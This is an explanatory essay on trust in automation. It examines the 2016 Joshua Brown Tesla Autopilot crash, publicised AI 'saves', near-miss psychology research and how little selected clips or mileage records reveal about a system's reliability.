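# Publicised rescues, product demonstrations and misplaced trust in AI

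## The Joshua Brown case and what it means to trust a machine the right amount

People learn what artificial intelligence (AI) can do partly by using it and partly from its publicised successes, such as a dashcam clip of a car avoiding a crash or a news story about a chatbot that detected a disease. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have written about trust in automation since the 1970s. They study when people rely on a system more or less than its performance justifies. There is little direct evidence on whether publicised successes lead people to rely on a system too much. One relevant case is that of Joshua Brown, who died in a crash in Florida in 2016, a month after he posted a clip of his car avoiding a truck. Investigators documented the crash thoroughly, but their work did not settle the question.

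### The clip and the crash

Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Canton, Ohio, had been a bomb-disposal technician in the US Navy and ran a company that set up internet access in rural areas. He bought a Tesla Model S in 2015 and called it Tessy. On 5 April 2016 he posted a 41-second dashcam clip on YouTube. In the clip, a truck carrying a boom lift joins from a road on the left and cuts across Brown's lane towards an exit on the right. His car moves right and the two vehicles do not collide.

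In his description of the clip, which appears in full in Jalopnik's *Man Killed In Self-Driving Tesla Recorded Video Of Autopilot Saving Him*, Brown wrote that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had "saved the car autonomously" and that he was "VERY impressed". He also admitted, "I actually wasn't watching that direction". By his account, he noticed the danger only when a chime signalled him to take over and the car swerved, and he then took over the steering. He had driven the car more than 39,000 miles and had tested its sensors and software a good deal, but never its side collision avoidance.

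The electric-vehicle site Electrek ran the clip as a great example of Tesla's emergency steering. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared it on Twitter on 17 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driver in fatal Tesla autopilot crash was ‘very impressed’*, and it went viral. In a New York Times profile that the Las Vegas Sun (2016) also carried, a neighbour said Brown was "absolutely thrilled" by Musk's attention.

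The cause of the swerve is less clear than it first appeared. The US National Transportation Safety Board's later report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), describes a feature that steers the car back to the middle of its lane when it drifts towards a vehicle alongside. That feature switches off whenever Autopilot's own steering is on, and Brown said Autopilot was on. If both accounts are right, the emergency steering that Electrek praised could not have acted. The swerve may have come from Autopilot's ordinary lane-keeping or partly from Brown's own steering.

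The version of Autopilot in Brown's car was partial driving automation, or Level 2 on the 0 to 5 scale published by the engineering body SAE International. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver must watch the road throughout and take over when the system meets something it cannot handle. From Level 3 upwards, the system is mainly responsible for watching the road. In Brown's car, one component held a set speed and kept a distance from the vehicle in front, and another, Autosteer, kept the car in its lane. The driver's part is harder than it sounds, because people are poor at monitoring automation, as the NTSB noted from the research literature, and do badly at tasks that consist of passive watching.

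On 7 May 2016 Brown finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, and set off for the next one in North Carolina. Near Williston a truck coming the other way turned left across his side of the highway. His Tesla was on Autopilot, travelling at 74 mph where the limit was 65. It hit the side of the trailer and went underneath, and the impact sheared off the roof. Brown died, and the truck driver was unhurt.

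### What the investigators found

Brown had Autopilot on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car detected his hands on the steering wheel seven times, for 25 seconds in all, and once went nearly six minutes between alerts without detecting them. It displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. The second, louder chime never sounded, because Brown touched the wheel each time and then let go. His last recorded action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, just under two minutes before the impact, and he did not brake or steer to avoid the crash.

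The 25 seconds became the best-known number in the case, but it comes from a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel, which is only an indirect sign of attention. A driver can watch the road with his hands in his lap, or hold the wheel while looking at a phone. The NTSB made the same point when it criticised Tesla's design. The final seconds offer stronger evidence of inattention. The board calculated from the slope of the road and the car's speed that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, said Brown should have been able to see the truck for seven seconds or more, as reported in Fortune's *Tesla Driver in Fatal 'Autopilot' Crash Got Numerous Warnings, Officials Say* (2017). On either figure, an attentive driver could have braked.

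The board could not determine why Brown was not attentive. The truck driver told the Associated Press that a Harry Potter film had been playing in the car. Police found a portable DVD player in the wreck but did not know whether it had been on, and the family's lawyer called the story "unequivocally false".

The car gave no warning of the trailer either. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, but the NTSB found a more general limitation. Tesla had designed the collision warning and automatic braking to detect vehicles travelling ahead in the same lane, not a trailer lying across the road. In NHTSA's track tests of a Model S and a comparable Mercedes, the Tesla's automatic braking avoided a crash in most of the rear-end scenarios, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing or turning across its path.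 A failure of that kind will recur, and in March 2019 another Tesla struck a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, a crash described in NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Newer cars do better, but not reliably. The trade magazine *Automotive Fleet*, which published Cullen's *NTSB Faults Trucker and Motorist in Fatal Tesla Crash* (2017), reported in November 2026 on tests of four current models by AAA, the American motoring association. Automatic braking prevented collisions in the standard intersection scenarios, but three of the four cars crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

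In its statement of probable cause for the crash that killed Brown, the NTSB first listed the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way, for which the Florida Highway Patrol also cited him. According to slides by NHTSA (2018), the driver first told federal crash investigators that he "did not see" the Tesla, then said in a second interview that he had stopped, seen no traffic and begun his turn before noticing the car coming over the rise. His blood contained traces of marijuana, but the NTSB could not tell whether it had impaired him. The board next listed Brown's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It named the design of Autopilot as a contributing factor, because it let Brown disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. Tesla had written in the owner's manual that Autosteer was for roads with entry and exit ramps and for a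 fully attentive driver, but the car let Brown use it on the highway near Williston, which has junctions and private driveways.

NHTSA had closed its own inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect, having concluded that the systems worked as designed. The NTSB instead examined whether the design kept drivers engaged, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, concluded that "system safeguards were lacking", as quoted in Fortune's *Tesla’s Autopilot Played a ‘Major Role’ in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017). Tesla replied that Autopilot "significantly increases safety". The company had already changed the software so that ignoring three warnings on one trip locked the driver out of Autosteer for a time.

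Brown's family did not blame the car. Their first statement, GlobeNewswire's *Statement of Joshua Brown's Family* (2016), attributed the collision to the truck. In September 2017, the day before the NTSB's hearing, they said that people had told them the car killed their son, and replied, "That is simply not the case." They described a small window of time when neither Brown nor the car noticed the truck, and said that zero tolerance for deaths would stop innovation, according to Fortune's *Family of Tesla Driver Killed in Autopilot Crash Does Not Blame Car* (2017). The full text, issued by their law firm, Landskroner Grieco Merriman, adds that Brown repeatedly stressed in his videos that the car was not autonomous and that the driver had to pay attention.

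### Whether the save changed his driving

Nobody knows whether the car's rescue of Brown in April led him to stop watching the road, and so to his death in May. The NTSB does not discuss the clip in its report. Tesla gave investigators driving data for the 42 hours before the crash, which doesn't show how long Brown kept his hands on the wheel in March, before the rescue. Older data may have existed, since the car's memory card typically keeps a record for the life of the vehicle, but the NTSB's report does not compare his driving before and after the rescue.

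The limited evidence suggests that Brown was in the habit of looking away before the rescue. He had been filming himself driving hands-free for months. In the April incident he was already looking elsewhere while the car drove, so the rescue cannot have caused that lapse. He had also driven tens of thousands of miles, most of them presumably uneventful. If experience taught him to look away, those miles gave him far more chances to learn it than one swerve did.

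The publicised save may still have affected how Brown drove. He already relied heavily on his car in March, and Musk's endorsement and a large audience could have confirmed his view and led him to rely on it more by late April. The near miss could also have frightened him into being more careful, and he could then have had an ordinary lapse on a long drive. People can take a narrow escape as a sign that the defences worked or that disaster came close, which researchers call the resilient and vulnerable readings. Brown's written comments are closer to the resilient reading. The nearest thing to an official view is a statement by Christopher Hart, a member of the safety board, appended to the report, which says that owners who are impressed by their cars "may experiment to find out how far they can stretch the boundaries". This was a conjecture about owners in general, and Hart offered no evidence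 that it described Brown. Tesla's advertising or the name Autopilot could also produce the same behaviour without any save.

Brown's clip was popular before the crash, but it became a cautionary tale because he died. No one investigates drivers who posted similar clips and then kept driving safely for years.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Some of the confusion about the case comes from using the word "trust" for several things. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, defines trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent, human or automated, expects it to help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but leave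 it off because switching it on is too much trouble, or use one she doubts because she has too much else to do.

The NTSB had evidence of how Brown relied on Autopilot. It inferred from this pattern of use that he did not understand the system's limits, though it allowed that he "either did not know of or did not heed" the guidance in the manual. A driver who does not know that Autopilot cannot detect crossing traffic has a false belief, but correcting beliefs would not help a driver who knows this and looks away anyway, whether he is taking a risk or is bored.

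Reliability, the third term, is how often a system performs correctly on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. (Lee and See speak more broadly of a system's capabilities.) After the crash, Tesla pointed out that drivers had covered 130 million miles on Autopilot without an earlier known death. NHTSA's track tests showed good performance with vehicles ahead and poor performance with vehicles crossing. The mileage figure and the test results can both be true of the same car, but a driver approaching a junction needs the test results.

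Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's reliability. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) names the corresponding errors of behaviour. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of too many false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have improved their work. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a task without proper regard for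 the effect on the people left in charge. Hart's complaint that carmakers had introduced automation "because we can" is close to an accusation of abuse in this sense.

A well-calibrated driver would base her trust on what Lee and See call a system's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). A clip like Brown's shows only performance, and only on a single occasion. The facts that mattered at Williston concerned process and purpose, and a driver could see thousands of miles of good performance without learning them. The braking system checked for vehicles ahead in the lane, and Tesla intended Autosteer for roads without crossing traffic.

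Most people who saw the clip had no experience of driving with Autopilot to judge it by. Lee and See note that a person's initial trust in someone they have never dealt with can come from reputation and gossip. If a video affects its viewers' trust, it presumably does so in the same way. But Lee and See drew their finding mainly from studies of people in organisations, and they noted that very little research had tested whether it applies to machines.

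### Right on average and wrong at the moment

Calibration in the simple sense concerns the level of trust. A person can get that level right and still have a serious problem, because a system's reliability varies from one situation to the next and her trust may not vary with it. Lee and See use the term resolution for how well trust tracks differences in what a system can do. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They also call trust specific when it attaches to a particular function of the system or changes with the circumstances.

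Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a car meets 1,000 events in which either the system or the driver must act. In 900 of them a vehicle ahead slows down, and the system copes with 99 per cent. In the other 100 a vehicle crosses the road, and the system copes with 9 per cent. Its overall reliability is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.891 + 0.009 = 0.90,

so it handles 900 events and fails in 100, of which 9 involve a vehicle slowing and 91 a vehicle crossing. Assume that a driver who is watching catches every failure.

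Ann believes that the system copes with 90 per cent of events of any kind, which is correct only as an average. She watches the road during a random half of the events, so she misses 50 of the 100 failures. Ben also believes the average is 90 per cent, but he knows how the rate differs between crossings and slowdowns. He also watches 500 events, but he chooses to watch all 100 crossings and 400 of the slowdowns. He looks away during the other 500 slowdowns, and because the system fails in one in a hundred of these, he misses 5 failures. Carla thinks the system copes with only 70 per cent of events of any kind. She watches 800 events and misses 20 failures.

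| Driver | Trust when a vehicle slows ahead | Trust when a vehicle crosses | Events watched | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 90% | 500 | 50 |
| Ben | 99% | 9% | 500 | 5 |
| Carla | 70% | 70% | 800 | 20 |

Ann and Ben trust the system equally on average and rely on it equally often, yet Ann misses ten times as many failures. Carla undertrusts the system on average and watches it much more than Ben does, but still misses more failures than he does. To match his 5 missed failures without telling the situations apart, she would have to watch 950 events out of 1,000, which is about as much work as driving the car herself. A general warning to be careful moves people from Ann's position towards Carla's. To reach Ben's, they need to know which situations the system handles badly.

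Ben knows what kind of event is coming, but real drivers may not. Knowing this requires a cue in advance. The type of road is a fairly good cue, since vehicles seldom cross a highway that can be entered only by ramps. A driver who obeyed Tesla's manual would have benefited from this cue without knowing anything about sensors, but Hart doubted that many owners read the manual. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build the restriction on road type into the car, so that the system works only on suitable roads and the driver no longer has to judge which ones those are.

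Brown's friends and videos suggest that he was better than most at judging Autopilot's limits. In October 2015 he filmed a difficult curve to show viewers "scenarios where the car does not do well". A high school classmate recalled that he knew the hill where Autopilot would disengage because it could not see far enough ahead. This seems to conflict with the NTSB's finding that he did not understand the system's limits, but the two may concern different limits. A driver can learn about the hill by driving it a few times. Ordinary driving would not reveal that the car cannot detect crossing trailers, because it drives well until a trailer crosses, and when one did at Williston, the car sounded no chime.

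## What counts as a save, and when it is also a warning

Joshua Brown believed that his car had saved him from a truck. A save is an event in which people credit an AI system with preventing harm. The system deserves that credit only if harm would have followed without it, and this counterfactual can't be observed. Dashcam footage can show that a truck missed a car, but not whether the two would have collided without the system.

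Someone who says "the AI saved me" is claiming that harm was coming, that the system prevented it, and that nothing else would have. A story can support one of these claims well and the others hardly at all.

### The evidence each premise needs

Whether harm was coming on a road depends mostly on positions, speeds and the time left to react, which a car's recorded data can supply. Judging this in a medical case requires a confirmed diagnosis and some knowledge of how patients with that condition fare when treatment comes late. Fright is weak evidence that harm was coming, because many alarming moments on a highway would have ended harmlessly if nobody had acted.

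Showing that the system prevented the harm requires a record of what it did and when. The driver's memory may not be enough, since car and driver can both act within the same second, which is one reason the cause of Brown's swerve remains unclear. Even with a good record, knowing who was in control at the end does not show who created the danger, whether in a rescue or a crash. Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash* describes a crash in Houston in August 2025, in which a Tesla Cybertruck pickup hit a concrete barrier where an overpass splits in two. The driver had allegedly been using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. Elon Musk replied that the logs showed she had switched it off four seconds before the impact. At 60 mph a car covers more than 100 metres in four seconds, so the vehicle could already have been heading for the barrier when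 she took over.

The premise that nothing else would have prevented the harm is usually the hardest to support. Without the system, the driver might still have looked up in time, the other driver might have braked, or an ambulance might have arrived. The best evidence is a comparison with similar people who did not have the system. An expert's opinion about the single case is weaker evidence, but it is often the only evidence available.

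"Without the system" can also mean two things. We can remove only the system's last action and leave everything else as it was, including a driver who is looking at his phone. Or we can remove the system from the whole journey, in which case he would have been steering and might well have been watching the road. The first comparison shows whether the rescue worked, and the second shows whether he was safer for having the system at all. A rescue can work even if having the system did not make him safer overall.

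### Near misses and how people read them

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in harm but didn't, partly by chance. In *Close encounters*, Dillon gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where the trees happen to stand. The International Civil Aviation Organization uses a broader definition. It includes any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation", as quoted in Georgetown University's account of a study of airlines. By that standard, Brown's encounter with the truck in April 2016 would have been worth recording no matter who or what was steering.

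Some saves are also near misses. If a car brakes for a pedestrian and would have done so on any similar occasion, the save owed little to luck. But if it braked only because the pedestrian happened to be wearing a light coat, the save was also a near miss.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study risk and decisions at Georgetown University, argue that people tend to count near misses as successes, feel safer and then take more risk. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they first tested how people judge near misses. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager who had the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's.

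Dillon and Tinsley's next experiments tested whether near misses change choices. Participants ran the daily operations of a vehicle and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. Everyone saw data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. The participants were students whose payoffs depended on the results, so they had a reason to choose carefully. The near-miss information led people to choose the riskier option.

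This need not be a mistake. Someone who doesn't know how often a risky act ends in an accident can reasonably learn from each time it doesn't. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, which they call Bayesian updating, but found that people who knew of a near miss felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They speculated that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules. If the same is true of drivers, a driver could correctly state a system's failure rate after a save and still feel safe enough to look away, and a survey of estimated failure rates alone would miss the change.

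The effect also depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating a household before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants varied in how much they knew about such hazards. Those who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (the "resilient" reading) underestimated the next danger and made riskier decisions, such as taking no precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened (the "vulnerable" reading) counteracted this and encouraged precautions.

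It is less clear that reading a near miss as a sign of vulnerability makes people more careful than hearing no story at all. In a hurricane experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who learned of a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard of no near miss or of one with prominent bad consequences. The reminder of harm therefore seems to have removed the harmless story's effect rather than made people extra cautious. The harmless story also made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

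Near misses seem to make even experts less cautious. Newswise reported on a 2011 paper by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin in which professional risk experts, like members of the public, behaved less protectively after near misses involving floods and hurricanes. But some people are more inclined than others to see a near miss as a warning rather than as reassurance. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures this tendency, and reports that the scores helped to predict how people responded to a near-disaster scenario. The same dashcam clip might therefore reassure one viewer and alarm another.

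None of these experiments involved AI, so I can only guess how far they carry over. People can credit a product when a car swerves, but not when a hurricane turns away, and this may make the resilient reading come more easily. But the driver has felt the swerve and perhaps been badly frightened, which ought to favour the vulnerable reading. People who watch the clip at home see the happy ending without feeling much of the fear, so if the theory applies to AI at all, I'd expect it to apply more to them than to the driver.

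### When the system helped to create the danger

A driver is not watching the road because the system is on. A truck cuts in, and the car avoids it. The driver admits he would have done nothing, so the car prevented harm and, on the narrow comparison, this is a real save.

Some invented numbers show how the wide comparison can give a different result. Suppose that an attentive driver avoids 99 hazards in 100, the system alone avoids 90, and an inattentive driver avoids none. A man who leaves everything to the system will have 90 saves and 10 crashes in 100 hazards. He would have had one crash if he had driven an ordinary car attentively. He could post 90 genuine clips of his car saving him, and at most one would show a hazard that he would have failed to avoid as an attentive driver.

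His defenders can fairly reply that drivers of ordinary cars look at their phones too. With these numbers, the man is better off with the system if he would otherwise have missed more than one hazard in eleven through inattention. If he would have missed half of them that way, he would have had about 50 crashes in the ordinary car, and the system cuts that to 10. The benefit therefore depends on how much the system adds to his inattention, which no clip can show. He would be safest keeping the system on and watching the road. If his lapses and the system's were independent, he would then crash once in 1,000 hazards.

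Either way, the save is also a warning, because it shows that nobody was watching the road. The next hazard may be one of the ten.

The case is simpler when the car escapes a danger that its own late braking created. For example, it might approach a stationary queue too fast, brake at the last moment and stop just short of the bumper ahead. Without that final braking it would have crashed, so it passes the narrow test. But a competent driver would have avoided the danger by slowing down earlier. The event is evidence of a fault, even though it may feel like a rescue to the person in the car.

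*Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a driver who said that a Tesla on a recent version of Full Self-Driving failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. If a car made the same mistake but then stopped by itself a metre from the train, a clip that began two seconds before the stop could look like a save.

### The drives to hospital

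In August 2026, stories circulated about Teslas that had helped drivers who fell ill. *開車開到失去意識！特斯拉自駕神救援狂飆送醫* (沈, 2026), an article for the Taiwanese site NOWnews, described a run of American cases that had revived discussion of what self-driving technology is good for. Similar stories had appeared since 2016. Less than three months after Brown died, a Missouri lawyer named Joshua Neally had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, while driving home. *Tesla Autopilot Drives Owner to Hospital During Pulmonary Embolism* (Morris, 2016) reported that he credited Autopilot with saving his life.

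The best documented of the recent drives took place on 15 November 2025. A man travelling from Atlanta to Birmingham, Alabama, in a Model Y developed severe chest pain and phoned his son. EVXL's *Tesla FSD v14 Drove a Man to the ER* (2026) describes what followed. The son, an authorised user of the car, found a hospital on a map and sent it to the car as a new destination through Tesla's app. The car had already passed the exit, so it left the highway at the next one, turned back and took local roads to the emergency room entrance in Carrollton, Georgia. The man was having a STEMI, a serious type of heart attack in which a coronary artery is usually blocked completely.

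Harm was almost certainly coming, but the car shares the credit for preventing it. The son chose the hospital and alerted its staff, who were ready when the car arrived. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026) reports that physicians said the ability to reroute the car remotely "likely helped save the man's life". This cautious statement concerns the rerouting at least as much as the driving. But rerouting would have achieved little if neither the man nor the car had been able to drive.

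The obvious alternative was to stop and call an ambulance. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving unbelievably helped save a Georgia man’s life* quotes the family as saying that doctors later told them he would have died if he had waited for one. This directly supports the premise that nothing else would have saved him, but it is a second-hand report of a judgement made after the event. Checking it would require knowing how quickly an ambulance could have reached that stretch of highway and what its crew could have done for him on the way to hospital.

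Tesla tells drivers with symptoms of a heart attack to pull over, stop and call 911, and the family member quoted by Supercar Blondie also recommends calling 911 first. By the family's account, following that advice would have killed this driver. One good outcome from going against the advice does not show that it is wrong, because advice has to suit most people who will follow it, and a driver who collapses alone in a moving car has no paramedic beside him.

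The drive also involved a good deal of luck. The man was able to make a phone call, his son answered, the son had access to the car, and the hospital turned out to specialise in cardiac care. A reader quoted by Torque News wrote that the system needs an emergency mode that heads for the nearest hospital if the driver loses consciousness. The drive can be both a real save and a near miss, and somebody who travels alone and has nobody to do what the son did has good reason to treat it as a warning.

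A case from 2024 is a weaker example of a save, because the danger did not begin on the road. The Driven's *Autonomous EV saves man* (2024) reports that MaxPaul Franklin, a producer in North Carolina, was already ill after his insulin pump malfunctioned when he made his way to his Model Y and had it drive him to hospital. The car may have got him there safely, but unless help was unavailable or very slow, he could have called an ambulance instead.

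### A chatbot in place of a nurse

Suppose a woman describes her symptoms to a chatbot late at night. It tells her to go to hospital, where doctors find a dangerous infection and treat it in time. But she had the number of a nurse's helpline on her fridge, and she would have rung it and been given the same advice if the chatbot had been offline. The chatbot caused her to go to hospital, but it made no difference to whether she lived.

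Philosophers of causation say that cases like this involve a backup cause. Such cases are easy to overlook because the backup is never needed. Suppose 100 people in the woman's position all go to hospital on a chatbot's advice. Without it, 80 would have rung the helpline, which would have sent 72 of them to hospital. If the other 28 would have stayed at home, the chatbot made the difference only for them. All 100 can truthfully say that it told them to go, and most have no way of knowing whether they would have gone without it.

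This still leaves the chatbot useful to 28 people, which is a lot, but it affects what the other 72 should conclude. If the woman asks the chatbot instead of the nurse next time, she needs a reason to think its advice is at least as good when the two disagree. Her save doesn't give her one, because the nurse would have given the same advice that night.

### When the resilient reading is correct

When a safeguard works against the hazard it was built for, the resilient reading is correct, and the save shouldn't be treated as a disaster that almost happened. A driver whose car brakes for a vehicle stopping ahead has seen the system do its job. If she concludes that she had a lucky escape and turns the system off, she makes herself less safe.

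Teslarati reported a save of this kind, described by a Cybertruck owner named Vohra. He passed out on a freeway while talking to his wife on the phone, with Full Self-Driving on. By his account, the car's driver-monitoring system detected this, and the car slowed down, put on its hazard lights and pulled over to the shoulder. His wife alerted the emergency services, who found him within five minutes. An unconscious driver at freeway speed is in obvious danger, he could not have helped himself, and the car responded with a function meant for drivers who stop responding. If the logs match his account, all three premises hold for the stop. They do not hold for the drive to the emergency room, which Vohra said the car made afterwards, because responders were with him by then and could presumably have arranged another way to get there.

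To judge whether a save deserves the resilient reading, it helps to ask whether the outcome would have been the same if the details had been slightly different. Vohra's phone call was not essential to the stop, whereas the Georgia drive depended on a phone call. The speed of the traffic, the width of the shoulder or the position of his head might have mattered, and only tests could show how much.

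Even when a save is rightly read as a sign of resilience, it is evidence only about the hazard that the safeguard handled. Pulling over to the shoulder protected Vohra, but a car that stops in the wrong place can put its driver in danger. In the same August, Lambert (2026) reported in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* that a Model 3 had been stopped on a freeway in Mesa with its driver assistance on when another vehicle hit it from behind, killing the Tesla's driver. A driver had died in nearly the same way in Florida a few weeks earlier.

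## What a published save reveals about reliability

Viewers can learn very little from a save about how often the system works, even if the save is genuine and owes nothing to luck, because they see it only if someone decides to post it. An invented example with two car models shows how much difference this makes.

### Two cars and their clips

Suppose models A and B each encounter 1,000,000 hazards a month, and A handles 99 per cent of them while B handles 90 per cent. Owners share a clip of one save in every 10,000, and nobody shares failures.

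| Per month | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Saves | 990,000 | 900,000 |
| Failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Shared clips of saves | 99 | 90 |

B fails ten times as often as A but produces nearly as many clips.

Suppose Dana is thinking of buying a car and doesn't know whether it performs like A or like B. She sees a clip in which it swerves around a truck. How far this should change her mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing such a clip if the car is like A, divided by the probability if it is like B. If she spends a lot of time online, she is almost certain to come across some clip in either case, so the ratio is about 1 and the clip should not change her mind. If she is online so little that any one clip has only a small chance of reaching her, the ratio rises to 99/90, or 1.1, which should still change her mind very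 little.

The clip barely helps her to rule out much worse cars either. A model that handled only 1 per cent of its hazards would have 10,000 saves a month and on average one clip. The chance of at least one clip in a month would be about 63 per cent, so the existence of a clip favours A over this car by only 1.6 to 1. Over a year even that small advantage disappears. A genuine clip does rule out a car that can never handle such a hazard.

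If Dana could find and count every clip, a total of 99 would favour A by about 1.5 to 1, but only if the owners of both models were equally keen to share. If B's owners posted one save in 7,500, B would produce 120 clips and look like the better car. In practice, the number of clips also depends on how many cars a company has sold and whether those cars have built-in cameras.

### A hazard of one's own

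Suppose instead that Dana borrows the car and meets some hazards herself. Nobody has picked these events for her, and she will see the failures as well as the saves. To learn from them correctly, she should use Bayes' rule and multiply her starting odds by the likelihood ratio of each event.

A save has a probability of 0.99 with A and 0.90 with B, so it favours A by 1.1 to 1. A failure has a probability of 0.01 with A and 0.10 with B, so it favours B by 10 to 1. If Dana begins with even odds, one save raises her probability that the car is like A from 50 to 52 per cent, while one failure would lower it to 9 per cent. Since 1.1 to the power of 24 is a little under 10, she needs about 24 saves to offset one failure.

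That may not take long. If there are 100,000 cars of each model on the road, each meets ten hazards a month, so after three months without a failure Dana has 30 saves. The odds are about 17 to 1 in favour of A. This assumes that the hazards are much alike. If all 30 were vehicles slowing down ahead, she has learned nothing about how the car handles vehicles that cross its path, which was the gap in Brown's experience.

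Selection neglect is treating chosen examples as if they were a random sample. The resulting error can be large. Suppose the car is really like B and Dana watches all 90 of its clips in a month. If she counts each clip as though it were a hazard of her own, she multiplies her odds by 1.1 ninety times and ends up more than 5,000 to 1 in favour of A, even though the clips gave her almost no reason to move from even odds.

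Publicised failures are a selected sample too. If reporters cover one failure in 100, A gets 100 news stories a month and B gets 1,000. A reader who sees one story about a crash would probably have seen one in either case, so the story is hardly better evidence than the clip. It could also mislead her more than the clip, because if she treated it like a failure she had experienced herself, she would shift the odds by a factor of 10.

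Failures are still more useful than saves in two ways. First, counting failures distinguishes the models far better, because 1,000 failures differ from 100 much more than 90 saves differ from 99. A regulator can also make the count nearly complete by requiring companies to report every crash. Second, investigators can study a single failure to find its cause. After the crash at Williston, they learned that Tesla had not designed the braking system to detect crossing traffic, which was useful to know regardless of how the crash had become public.

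### How much trouble-free driving proves

Many drivers will say their car has never let them down. That record was not chosen for its good outcome, at least from the driver's own point of view, but it may be too short to prove much.

If a system fails on a proportion *p* of occasions, the probability of *n* occasions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with the record at the usual 95 per cent level. For large *n* this rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Dana's 30 hazards without a failure give an upper bound of about 10 per cent, which is just about enough to exclude model B.

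Crashes are much rarer than hazards, so it takes a far longer record to show that a system avoids them. Brown had driven more than 39,000 miles when he posted his clip. Even if he had covered every mile on Autopilot without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate, by the rule of three, would have been one per 13,000 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles on average. His experience was therefore compatible with a system that crashed 40 times as often as ordinary drivers.

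In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used the accident rates of human drivers in the United States as the standard. The last column gives the distance a fleet must cover without a single event of that kind to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human rate.

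| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. After Brown's crash, Tesla said that drivers had covered 130 million miles on Autopilot without an earlier known death. By the same rule, that record gives an upper bound of 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the national rate. Including Brown's death raises the bound to about 3.6.

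A perfect record is also the easiest case to assess. A fleet that drives far enough will have some deaths, and estimating its death rate to within 20 per cent takes roughly 96 of them, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. Fleets have grown since 2016 and accumulate miles faster, but the number of miles required is the same.

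A researcher in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that this calculation assumes nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage. The researcher prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence the engineers already had. No company would build a vehicle without taking many precautions, so in terms of Bayes' rule, the engineers start with favourable odds. But the researcher adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence beforehand. Outsiders may have no way to check that initial confidence. If the car or its use changes, the earlier miles may no longer be good evidence of its safety.

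### Whether people allow for selection

A careful viewer could avoid Dana's mistake by remembering that somebody chose the clip. Several experiments have tested whether people correct for this kind of selection, though none used AI.

Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett (1980) gave people a vivid story about a woman who abused the welfare system, telling some that she was typical of welfare recipients and others that she was not. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, the story made attitudes towards welfare less positive in both groups. In a second experiment, people watched an interview with a prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal, and they generalised to other guards even when told that this one was unusual.

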